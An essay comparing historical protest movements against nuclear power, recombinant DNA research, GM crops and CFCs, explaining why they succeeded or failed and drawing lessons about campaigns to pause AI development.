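A country that gives up nuclear power risks much less than one that gives up nuclear weapons, because it can burn coal or import electricity instead. In the 1970s, opponents in West Germany, Austria, France and the United States fought similar reactors with similar methods, including marches, lawsuits and the occupation of building sites. Germany eventually closed all its reactors. Austria finished one but never switched it on. France built 58 reactors of its standard type, which came to supply about three-quarters of its electricity. American utilities completed more than a hundred and cancelled roughly as many.

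### Kitschelt's comparison

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt gave the best-known explanation for such differences in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Kitschelt asked how open each state was to new demands and how well it could carry out its decisions. A state is more open if it has several parties, a legislature that can defy the government, and officials who bargain with new groups. It can carry out its decisions more easily if power is centralised, the government controls the industry and courts seldom interfere.

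The openness of a political system mainly affects opponents' tactics. Those who can get a hearing tend to lobby and sue, while those who are shut out tend to confront the police. The state's ability to act mainly affects results. A weak state struggles to build reactors against opposition, but it also struggles to adopt new policies that opponents want.

| Country | Open to new demands? | Able to carry out its decisions? | What Kitschelt's theory predicts | Average plant delay by 1984 |
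|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Opponents work through parties and change policy | 26 months |
| United States | Yes | No | Opponents use hearings and courts, and policy stalls | 86 months |
| West Germany | No | No | Opponents sue and confront, and policy stalls | 56 months |
| France | No | Yes | Opponents confront, and the government carries on | 16 months |

The delays, for plants due to open between 1976 and 1980, fit the theory well. In Sweden, a 1980 referendum led parliament to promise an end to nuclear power by 2010, but it later dropped the promise.

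### Germany, from Wyhl to the last three reactors

In February 1975 a few hundred people occupied the building site of a reactor at Wyhl, a wine-growing village on the upper Rhine. Police removed them, but a few days later thousands took the site back. They stayed for most of the year, until the builder, the state government and the protesters informally agreed to a halt to construction, according to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*.

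The opponents also went to court. Under German law, a lawsuit against a building permit stopped the work unless the licensing authority declared that the public interest required it to continue. The authority did so at Wyhl, warning of a power shortage, but in March 1975 a court in Freiburg found the warning unconvincing and overturned the declaration. A higher court later allowed construction, but by then the state government no longer thought the plant urgent. The plant was never built, and the site became a nature reserve.

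The conflict became national in late 1976 at Brokdorf, near the North Sea, where builders moved equipment in overnight and about 10,000 people fought the police. The parties in the federal government, the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats, began to split over nuclear power. In 1977 courts suspended construction at Brokdorf and three other sites. The Brokdorf judges asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians contradicted each other about it. In 1976 parliament had also given judges more to rule on by requiring every necessary precaution in light of current science without saying what that meant.

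The authorities began to refuse licences unless the applicant could show a workable plan for the waste. They issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982, a de facto moratorium. But they let most of the projects already under way go ahead, and Brokdorf opened in October 1986. As of 1986, Kitschelt could find no case in West Germany or the United States in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a licence.

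Kitschelt argued that closed states also face pressure to change their political system, for instance through new parties. Opponents of nuclear power helped found the German Greens in 1980. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the Social Democrats adopted a phase-out policy, and in 1998 they formed a government with the Greens. Their 2002 law banned new reactors and allowed each existing one to generate a fixed amount of electricity before closing, equal to about 32 years of operation on average.

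In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, which Harrison reports was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to their owners. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Merkel suspended the extension three days later, and large marches followed. On 27 March the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, to lead a state government for the first time. At the end of June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close all the reactors by the end of 2022. The government postponed the last closures until 15 April 2023 because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut gas supplies. The three reactors that closed that day were the only ones on which construction had begun after the halt of 1977 to 1982.

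Harrison, after a few hours' research, estimates that protest raised the chance of Germany's phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. That seems low if it is meant to cover the whole history. The 2011 decision largely restored the timetable of the 2002 law, which would have been very unlikely without a party that came out of the anti-nuclear movement. Fukushima explains why a conservative government changed its mind in 2011, but France and Britain kept their reactors after the same accident, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

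### Austria's 50.47%

Austria's electricity companies built a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube north-west of Vienna, with the support of both large parties, the unions and the employers. Bayer points out in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* that Austria was a closed state by Kitschelt's criteria, because these few organisations settled almost everything between them. Kitschelt's theory therefore gives no reason to expect the reactor's opponents to win.

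According to Bayer, the Austrian government accidentally helped opponents of nuclear power by organising public meetings in 1976 at which experts would explain the technology to the undecided. Opponents filled the halls and challenged the experts, and the national media reported the arguments. The conservative People's Party, then in opposition, saw a chance to embarrass the Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky. In 1978 its leader said that the party still supported nuclear power in principle but that the safety questions remained open. Kreisky did not want sole responsibility for the plant and called a referendum.

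Polls predicted a clear yes. Shortly before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his political opponents a reason to vote no. The result on 5 November 1978 was 1,576,839 votes for opening the plant and 1,606,308 against (49.53% to 50.47%), according to the Zwentendorf power plant's *The year 1978*. If 14,735 people had voted yes instead of no, the plant would have opened. The westernmost state, Vorarlberg, voted 84.4% no. About 20,000 people had marched there against a planned Swiss reactor near the border. In districts loyal to the People's Party, many voters stayed at home.

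Kolb calls the result something of an accident, and Bayer gives more credit to the quarrel between the parties than to the movement. Both judgements seem fair, but there would probably have been no quarrel or referendum if the movement had not made the plant controversial.

The decision lasted even though public opinion later moved in favour of opening the plant. Parliament banned nuclear power that December, and both large parties accepted that only another referendum could reverse the ban. The Social Democrats tried to arrange a second vote in March 1985 and failed, and the owners began to sell the fuel and equipment. The project had cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, according to the Zwentendorf power plant's *After the referendum*. Chernobyl ended any prospect of a revival the next year, and the Austrian constitution now forbids nuclear power stations, according to Haus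 der Geschichte Österreich's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*.

### France

France's anti-nuclear movement began before Germany's and was at first larger. In 1974, after the oil crisis, the government announced a huge building programme without a vote in parliament. The state owned the electricity company, EDF, which could borrow cheaply and order reactors in series.

In July 1977, between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on the site of an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville. The march turned into a battle with the police, whose grenade killed a demonstrator. Kolb writes that the French movement lost much of its credibility and never fully recovered. The German movement survived similar violence at Brokdorf, partly because leading politicians had begun to take its side. In France, the Socialists were divided, and the parties argued mostly about who should own the industry and profit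 from it.

French opponents sued over more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981. France had no atomic energy law that set out safety principles, so courts could usually consider only whether officials had followed procedure, and they dismissed most of the cases. When an administrative court did rule for the opponents, an appeal court overturned the ruling within months.

Opponents did win at Plogoff in Brittany, where local people resisted for years and President Mitterrand cancelled the plant after his election in 1981. His government otherwise only trimmed the programme, mainly because France was heading for an electricity surplus. It also allowed local referendums on nuclear projects, but regional authorities could overrule them.

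### The United States

An American utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, and opponents could demand a public hearing on each. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing agency had to make its own assessment of environmental damage. Licensing almost stopped for about 18 months while the agency rewrote its rules. In 1978 the Supreme Court limited this kind of court intervention by telling judges not to impose hearing procedures that Congress had not required.

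States and counties could obstruct reactors too. In 1976 California banned new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of the waste. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, federal regulators began requiring evacuation plans. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The owner finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion, never ran it commercially, and sold it to the state for one dollar.

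Site occupations had less effect. In 1977 police arrested 1,414 people occupying the site at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where a utility planned two reactors. The utility cancelled one and went bankrupt in 1988, but the other opened in 1990.

### Divided leaders

Kolb tested Kitschelt's idea on 18 countries. For each country, he calculated the share of reactors planned before Chernobyl that were never built or were closed early. Openness made no clear difference across all 18, but it did matter among the 14 that already had nuclear power or had begun to build it when the opposition emerged. In the other four, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, opponents stopped the first plant before anyone had spent much money on it. The best predictor was disagreement among political leaders, and the size of the movement had no clear effect.

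These results would explain both the Austrian vote and the French failure. However, Kolb ranks West Germany among the most open states, while Kitschelt ranks it as closed. Kolb counts its courts, federal system and upper house as points of access, and Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* also describes German opponents using official channels. The theory is hard to refute if one of its main cases can be classified as either open or closed. Another weakness is that Kolb's measure attributes every unbuilt reactor to the movement, including those that companies cancelled because they no longer needed the electricity.

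### Rising costs and slower demand

American electricity use grew by about 7% a year before 1973, enough to double in ten years, but by less than 3% a year afterwards. Utilities had ordered reactors expecting the faster growth to continue. They placed about 40 orders in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, so orders collapsed before the mass arrests at Seabrook and Three Mile Island. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes the halt to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's steadily tightening regulation, but the commission only began work in 1975, when orders had already collapsed.

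Costs rose as well. *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) found that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their estimates, excluding interest. French costs rose much less. France's national audit office calculated in 2012 that, adjusted for inflation, a megawatt of capacity cost about €1.1 million at the first plant of the standard type and €1.4 million to €2.1 million at the last ones. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) examined 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that rising costs are not inevitable with nuclear power.

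Opponents may have caused some of the American and German cost increases. Consider a hypothetical loan of $2 billion at 10% interest for a nearly finished plant. A six-year delay, about the American average in the early 1980s, would raise the debt to about $3.5 billion before the plant sold any electricity. Kolb cites a 1981 estimate that German nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7 without court delays and changes in safety requirements. That estimate assumes every new safety rule was avoidable, so it probably exaggerates the opponents' effect.

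Costs also rise where there is hardly any protest. The French reactor at Flamanville, which joined the grid in 2024, cost about four times its original budget, and two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than twice theirs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes over half of the rise in American construction costs from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour, although tighter regulation may have required some of that supervision.

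Cost and demand therefore seem to explain most of the cancelled American orders, though opponents made a bad investment worse. In Germany, delays caused by opponents gave companies time to discover that they had overestimated demand, and they abandoned plants that they might otherwise have finished. Demand slowed in France too, but the state was determined to build, and EDF continued until it had a surplus.

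The economic explanation fails for Zwentendorf, Shoreham and Germany's reactors, which political decisions stopped after they were built. The owners of Zwentendorf and Shoreham had already spent the construction money, and Germany's reactors were cheap to run when the government closed them.

### What the opposition cost

Germany's 17 reactors supplied more than a fifth of its electricity in 2010. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates, from hourly power plant data, that the reactors closed after Fukushima were replaced mostly by coal power and imports. It puts the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution, and concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

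An earlier version of their paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. That version valued the harm from pollution at $8.7 billion, or about $7.9 million per death, and a lower value per death would shrink the total. If Harrison's estimate of 10 to 30 points is right, protest caused on average 110 to 330 of those deaths each year. Annual deaths have probably fallen since, as Germany has burned less coal.

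The loss is harder to measure elsewhere. Austria built a coal-fired power station at Dürnrohr, a few kilometres from Zwentendorf. In 1973 the US government expected reactors to supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. In 2000 they supplied about 20%, and coal supplied about half. But the forecast assumed growth in demand that didn't happen, so opponents can't be held responsible for the whole gap.

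### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

Belgium's parliament repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025. Swiss voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017, and in August 2025 their government proposed lifting it. In 2015 France set a target of cutting nuclear power to half of its electricity. It closed one plant, abandoned the target in 2023 and now plans at least six new reactors.

In 2025, US regulators allowed the closed Palisades plant in Michigan to return to operating status. President Trump ordered them that May to decide on new licences within 18 months, which leaves opponents less time to use the hearings. Microsoft has agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to supply its data centres, which now also face local opposition.

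Austria has kept its ban for 48 years. It has plenty of hydropower and can import electricity, so refusing reactors has cost it little. Dafoe's argument from rivalry therefore has little force there. Germany's exit from nuclear power has cost much more. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called it a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, but his coalition had taken office without a plan to reopen any reactor. Demolition is making reopening harder. In October 2025 engineers blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria, once one of the country's largest nuclear plants.

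## Recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops

In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, intervened in research on recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genes from one organism into another. Biologists at Harvard and MIT were still learning the technique, whereas opponents of nuclear power mostly fought over building sites, long after scientists had finished the basic research. Some biologists feared that a harmless gut bacterium might pick up a cancer gene, or that a dangerous one might become resistant to antibiotics, and then escape from the lab.

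### Cambridge stops the riskier experiments

Harvard wanted a laboratory for riskier recombinant DNA work. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting about the building in a local paper's classified pages, without mentioning recombinant DNA (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The public learned of the plan largely because insiders talked. Several Harvard biologists objected, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to observe an internal review. On 8 June a weekly newspaper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings, and the council acted within a month of the newspaper story.

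On 7 July it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended into early 1977. Scheffler describes a halt to all recombinant DNA work. But Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), by left-wing scientists who wanted a wider ban, complained that the halt covered only experiments needing P3 or P4, the two strictest of four levels of physical containment. P3 laboratories restrict entry and keep the air pressure low so that air flows inwards, and P4 laboratories add air locks and showers. The complaint is probably accurate, because it was about work that continued at Harvard and MIT. If so, the moratorium interrupted few experiments, since Harvard had not yet built its P3 laboratory, although MIT had one.

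The council also appointed a review board of fewer than ten residents. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none had done biological research (Cambridge Day, 2026). The board met twice a week for about four months and ran itself like a jury. It heard 75 hours of testimony, deliberated for 25 more, and unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones (*Testing 'God's Law'*, The Harvard Crimson).

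On 7 February 1977 the council adopted nearly all of this by 9 votes to 0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned experiments more hazardous than the P3 level. For P3 work, it required weakened bacteria that federal officials had certified as unlikely to survive outside. Institutions had to write a safety manual, train their staff, investigate unusual staff illnesses, and give a community representative a seat on their safety committees. A new city committee reviewed every proposal and could visit the laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, which was trivial for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

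### The scientists' own pause

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Most researchers complied. The field was small, and many of its members depended on the same journals and funders.

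In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume the recombinant DNA experiments they had paused. They agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Most work could restart on those terms, but they put off experiments with highly dangerous microbes, with genes for toxins, and with more than ten litres of culture that might make something harmful. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, issued binding guidelines based on these proposals in June 1976.

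The scientists at Asilomar discussed how to do the research safely, but they did not ask local residents whether it should happen near them. The Cambridge board objected to leaving that judgement to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". The federal guidelines also applied only to researchers who took federal money, whereas the Cambridge ordinance covered anyone doing the research in the city, which became important when companies arrived.

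Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that people took the scientists' pause as an admission of guilt, a reaction its organisers had not expected. AI developers probably know that they might get the same reaction if they halted work voluntarily.

### What happened to the research and the industry

The ordinance did slow some scientists down. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, complained to MIT that the ordinance forbade work the federal guidelines allowed. Harvard researchers had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their building was ready, and the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory.

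Companies came to prefer Cambridge. When Biogen, which Gilbert had helped found, was looking for an American site in 1980, one of its investors warned against the city. But its scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and an executive pointed out that Cambridge had already had its fight, while the surrounding towns were still unpredictable. Biogen told the city that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules, and helped revise them. It accepted inspections and fees but resisted a full permit review every year, which would have let the city shut a plant after the company had spent millions on it. The council replaced the review with an annual inspection.

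The Genetics Institute, another start-up, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to question its plans, and the city seemed ready to ban the work. The company met similar protests in Boston and moved to Cambridge in 1982. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had rules of their own, often at the request of developers and biotech companies. Scheffler explains in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) that a bank lending for construction cares a great deal about whether the building will still have its permits and sewer access in ten years.

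Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance anchored the industry in Cambridge. The universities seem at least as important, because both companies insisted on being close to them. The San Francisco area also became a biotech centre, and firms there often chose towns with lenient rules. The Cambridge rules clearly did not drive the industry away, but it is harder to show that they attracted it.

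A residents' committee warned that a recombinant DNA accident could be worse than one in nuclear weapons testing, but Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from the technology anywhere. The ordinance can't explain much of this record, since laboratories elsewhere did the same work under lighter rules without disaster. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, thinks people in the debate exaggerated the risk of accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.

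### Europe stops approving GM crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops brought recombinant DNA from the laboratory into food. Most of the first successful ones tolerated a weedkiller or made their own insecticide. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, and shipments soon reached Europe.

Two events unrelated to GM crops came at a bad time for the industry. In March 1996 the British government admitted, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, that mad cow disease had probably spread to humans. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Newspapers covered GM crops much more, and more critically, afterwards. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

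Protests were small but easy to photograph. Activists blocked ships carrying GM soya, dressed as superheroes to occupy an office of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, and stripped at a world food summit. Others destroyed trial crops, often at night, knowing that each attack made the next trial more expensive. In 2000 an English jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists who had attacked a field of GM maize. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to run trials once approval looked unlikely.

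British supermarkets then dropped GM ingredients, starting with the frozen food chain Iceland in March 1998. The other large chains had done the same by the spring of 1999. Meanwhile, several governments banned GM crops that the European Union had already approved.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. At the time a proposal needed 62 of the 87 weighted votes in the EU's Council of Ministers, so 26 votes could block it. These five governments had 30. The European Commission could still have approved products itself when ministers failed to decide, as it had with a GM maize in 1997, but it chose not to. The result was a de facto moratorium. No government or institution formally adopted it, according to the case summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on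 environmental law.

### The same companies in two markets

In *Targeting capital*, Schurman and Munro compare Britain, where campaigners effectively closed the market for GM food, with the United States, where similar campaigners had almost no effect. They look for the explanation in how the food industry is organised, which scholars of protest had mostly neglected because they focused on the state.

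A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, many under their own names, so shoppers who objected to GM ingredients knew which company to blame and could switch to a competitor. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chain makes £5 profit on every £100 of sales and that GM ingredients would save it another 10p. Losing 2% of its customers would wipe out that saving. Campaigners therefore needed to persuade only a small minority of shoppers to change shops. If the ingredients had saved £5 instead, the chain could have lost half its customers and still made the same profit.

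By 1999, farmers in the United States had planted GM varieties on about half of their soya fields, and grain merchants mixed the GM harvest with the rest. Regulators did not require labels. Most of the maize and soya went into animal feed, oil and sweeteners, so shoppers had few visible GM products to refuse. Campaigners also had fewer places to block approval than in Europe, where a handful of governments could delay a decision for all the others.

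American companies dropped some GM crops when a few large buyers feared the consequences of buying them. Monsanto stopped selling a GM potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other big customers turned it down. In 2004 it shelved a GM wheat because North American farmers worried about losing sales to Europe and Japan, so European shoppers had some influence over what Kansas farmers planted.

Europe's refusal also had limits. Its livestock farmers went on importing millions of tonnes of GM soya a year because they could not easily replace it, and shops did not have to label meat from animals fed on it.

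### From moratorium to partial reversal

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 its panel found that the moratorium had run from October 1998 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delay". It also found that national bans on approved crops broke WTO rules because governments had not carried out risk assessments. According to *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, an analysis for the American Society of International Law, the panel did not rule on whether GM products were safe. The judgment changed little because the EU had begun approving products again in 2004, after adopting the labelling rules the five governments wanted.

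European farmers still planted very few GM crops. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the cultivation of approved GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use, and more than half of them used the power. By 2018 Europe had roughly 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, nearly all in Spain, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

The EU has begun to loosen its rules for newer methods that edit a plant's own genes or add genes from plants it could breed with. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants fell under the GM law. In June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that will treat plants with limited changes, of a kind conventional breeding could also produce, much like ordinary ones. It will apply from July 2028, according to the European Commission. Plants with more extensive changes will stay under the GM law, and governments may still ban their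 cultivation. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide cannot use the easier route, as The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic production* explains, so the traits that people protested against in the 1990s remain restricted.

The French campaign group Inf'OGM (2026) says the law deregulates the vast majority of the planned new GM plants. Supporters appealed to competition. The European Parliament's press release, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, listed competitiveness and less dependence on imports among the benefits for farmers. The outcome is close to what Dafoe's argument would lead us to expect, although it took 28 years and left the older crops under the old rules.

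### The cost of refusing, and the harms

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) is the strongest evidence that Europe gave up benefits by restricting GM crops. It combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37% on average, with larger gains in developing countries. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a US National Academies report, found no evidence that national yields of American maize, soya or cotton rose faster after farmers switched to GM varieties, so 22% would be a poor estimate of the yield gains European farmers missed.

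The same committee found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were riskier to eat than conventional ones. But it confirmed one of the environmental worries. Heavy use of a single weedkiller on GM fields had bred resistant weeds, a serious problem for farmers.

Some of the burden fell on people who had no part in the decision. In 2002, during a food crisis, Zambia turned away American GM maize, mainly over health fears but partly to protect its exports to Europe. The protests also affected medicine. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that the movement weakened biotechnology's supporters inside some firms, which moved investment away from projects in Germany. Getting a plant through the EU's process could take over ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques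 (NGTs)* (2026). Monsanto, which the movement disliked, could afford that more easily than a university could.

### GM protests as a model for pausing AI

Harrison, who also compared protests against several technologies, made a longer study of the GM case in 2023 to assess whether protests could bring about an American-led pause in AI development within about five years. The study drew on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, chose GM crops because powerful companies were promoting them and no disaster had shown them to be dangerous. Harrison identified what had helped the GM campaigners and checked whether AI campaigners had it too.

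Harrison found some grounds for optimism. Many Europeans already disliked GM crops before the scares of 1996, and in 2023 more than half of Americans supported some kind of pause in AI. Small protests could attract heavy coverage, as one did in London that May when OpenAI's chief executive spoke there. The scares that moved public opinion had little to do with GM food, so opinion on AI might also shift without a real catastrophe. ChatGPT's release, though, had not shifted it much.

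Harrison also judged that AI companies were lobbying no harder than biotech companies had in the 1990s, when Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign. That comparison is now out of date, because worldwide GM seed sales in 1999 were $2.3 billion, about a fifteenth of Anthropic's current annual revenue alone.

The two technologies differ most in how easily people can refuse them. GM food offered shoppers almost nothing, and they could buy the ordinary kind instead. More than a quarter of the public was already using AI every day in 2023. Harrison replies that a pause on training new models would let people keep the ones they have, which is true but does not help a boycott. Harrison also doubted that boycotts could stop AI development, since the companies were not chasing short-term profit and gave many products away. Revenue matters more to them now that they have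 huge bills. But a business that saves a lot of money by using AI is like the hypothetical supermarket that saves £5, and it will put up with many unhappy customers.

AI may also be harder than GM crops for one government to control. A European government could keep a crop out of its fields without a treaty. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that disguises a user's location rose by 400%. A single US state that restricted training might lose the companies to another state. Harrison concedes that a lasting limit might need an international agreement, because governments see AI as a race and never saw GM crops that way. But he thinks the United States could impose a temporary pause alone through its control over advanced chips.

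Harrison gave the most weight to the lack of political allies. When the five governments blocked approvals in 1999, France and Italy had environment ministers from Green parties, while in 2023 no party in power anywhere backed a pause in AI. Harrison concluded that a pause would be hard to win in the short run, and advised campaigners to name the companies responsible, work with artists and avoid sabotage. The German Greens' 18-year wait to enter national government suggests that it can take a long time to gain allies in office.

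## CFCs and solar geoengineering

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and solar geoengineering both affect the stratosphere, the layer of air from about 11 to 50 km up. Companies had sold CFCs profitably for decades before chemists warned that these gases destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Solar geoengineering is a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most often with particles sprayed into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on a large scale. Governments took CFCs off the market almost everywhere between 1987 and 2010. Opponents of geoengineering had much less to stop, and between 2011 and 2024 scientists abandoned the two best-known experiments without releasing anything.

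### The spray can

CFCs do not burn, poison people or react with much, which made them ideal for refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability made CFCs a threat to the ozone layer. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up until ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way.

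About half of American CFCs went into aerosol cans, and shoppers could easily switch to pump sprays, roll-ons and sticks. S. C. Johnson, a large maker of household products, announced in June 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. Richard Benedick, who later led the American treaty negotiators, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the US market for spray cans had fallen by nearly two-thirds before the government acted. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in all but essential aerosols. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, so shoppers were acting on a theory, but it concerned a product they used at home.

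Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of national aerosol bans in the late 1970s by 5 to 25 percentage points. The boycott probably mattered more through its effect on sales than through the law, because manufacturers who had already switched propellants had little reason to fight a ban. Many of them saved money by switching, since propane and butane were cheaper.

Shoppers could not choose CFC-free refrigerators or car air conditioners, or circuit boards cleaned without CFC solvents. These uses kept growing, and by about 1986 the world was producing more CFCs than in 1974.

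### Why the producers changed sides

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. It then maintained for more than a decade that no such evidence existed. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed further limits in 1980, producers and users formed a lobby group to oppose them, and the Reagan administration let the proposal lapse. DuPont soon wound down its search for substitutes.

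In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to regulate CFCs. The settlement gave the agency a 1987 deadline, so American producers faced the prospect of national rules that their foreign competitors would escape. In May 1985 British scientists reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. The industry lobby and DuPont backed international limits in September 1986.

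James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont expected to gain from a ban on CFCs. CFCs were cheap commodities that made up about 2% of its sales, and a ban would create a market for more expensive substitutes that few rivals could make. The timing of DuPont's final decision suggests that scientific evidence mattered too. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the science did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well, and nine days later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Its commercial prospects can hardly have changed in those three weeks, though DuPont would have been harder to persuade if it had not been developing substitutes.

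### How the treaty worked

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required richer countries to hold CFC consumption at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998, and it set similar limits on production. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys relative to CFC-11, a common refrigerant.

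A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (weight 1) and 1,000 tonnes of the solvent CFC-113 (weight 0.8) had a weighted total of 1,800. It could meet the 50% limit of 900 by giving up all its CFC-11 and none of its CFC-113, or by giving up all its CFC-113 and 100 tonnes of its CFC-11. Industries could therefore start with whichever uses were easiest to replace.

Members could also tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which bound all members without new ratification. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. Harrison puts the influence of protest on the 1990 tightening at only 1 to 10 points, which seems reasonable given the alarming evidence that had arrived since 1987.

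Trade limits discouraged countries from staying out of the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, then stop selling CFCs to them, and eventually stop importing goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member shrank the market left to non-members. The trade limits reversed the penalty that Dafoe's mechanism predicts for refusing a technology, because countries that kept CFCs lost customers.

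Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, but India and China still refused to join in 1987. Both wanted cheap refrigerators, and richer countries had caused nearly all the damage. The London meeting set up a fund to pay poorer countries the extra cost of switching. It began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if the two countries joined. Both had joined by 1992, and the fund has since received more than $4 billion.

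Air measurements can reveal violations of the CFC ban, as they could for the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities cracked down.

### Substitutes and the ozone layer

Substitutes made the treaty politically possible, because no government had to ask voters to give up refrigeration. But negotiators agreed to the 50% cut before anyone was selling a proven replacement for the coolant in cars and refrigerators, and the prospect of a guaranteed market gave companies a reason to finish developing one. Electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or avoid the need to clean them.

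Hydrofluorocarbons, one group of CFC replacements, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 members agreed to phase them down as well. The phase-down should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to Braun (2023), in *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*.

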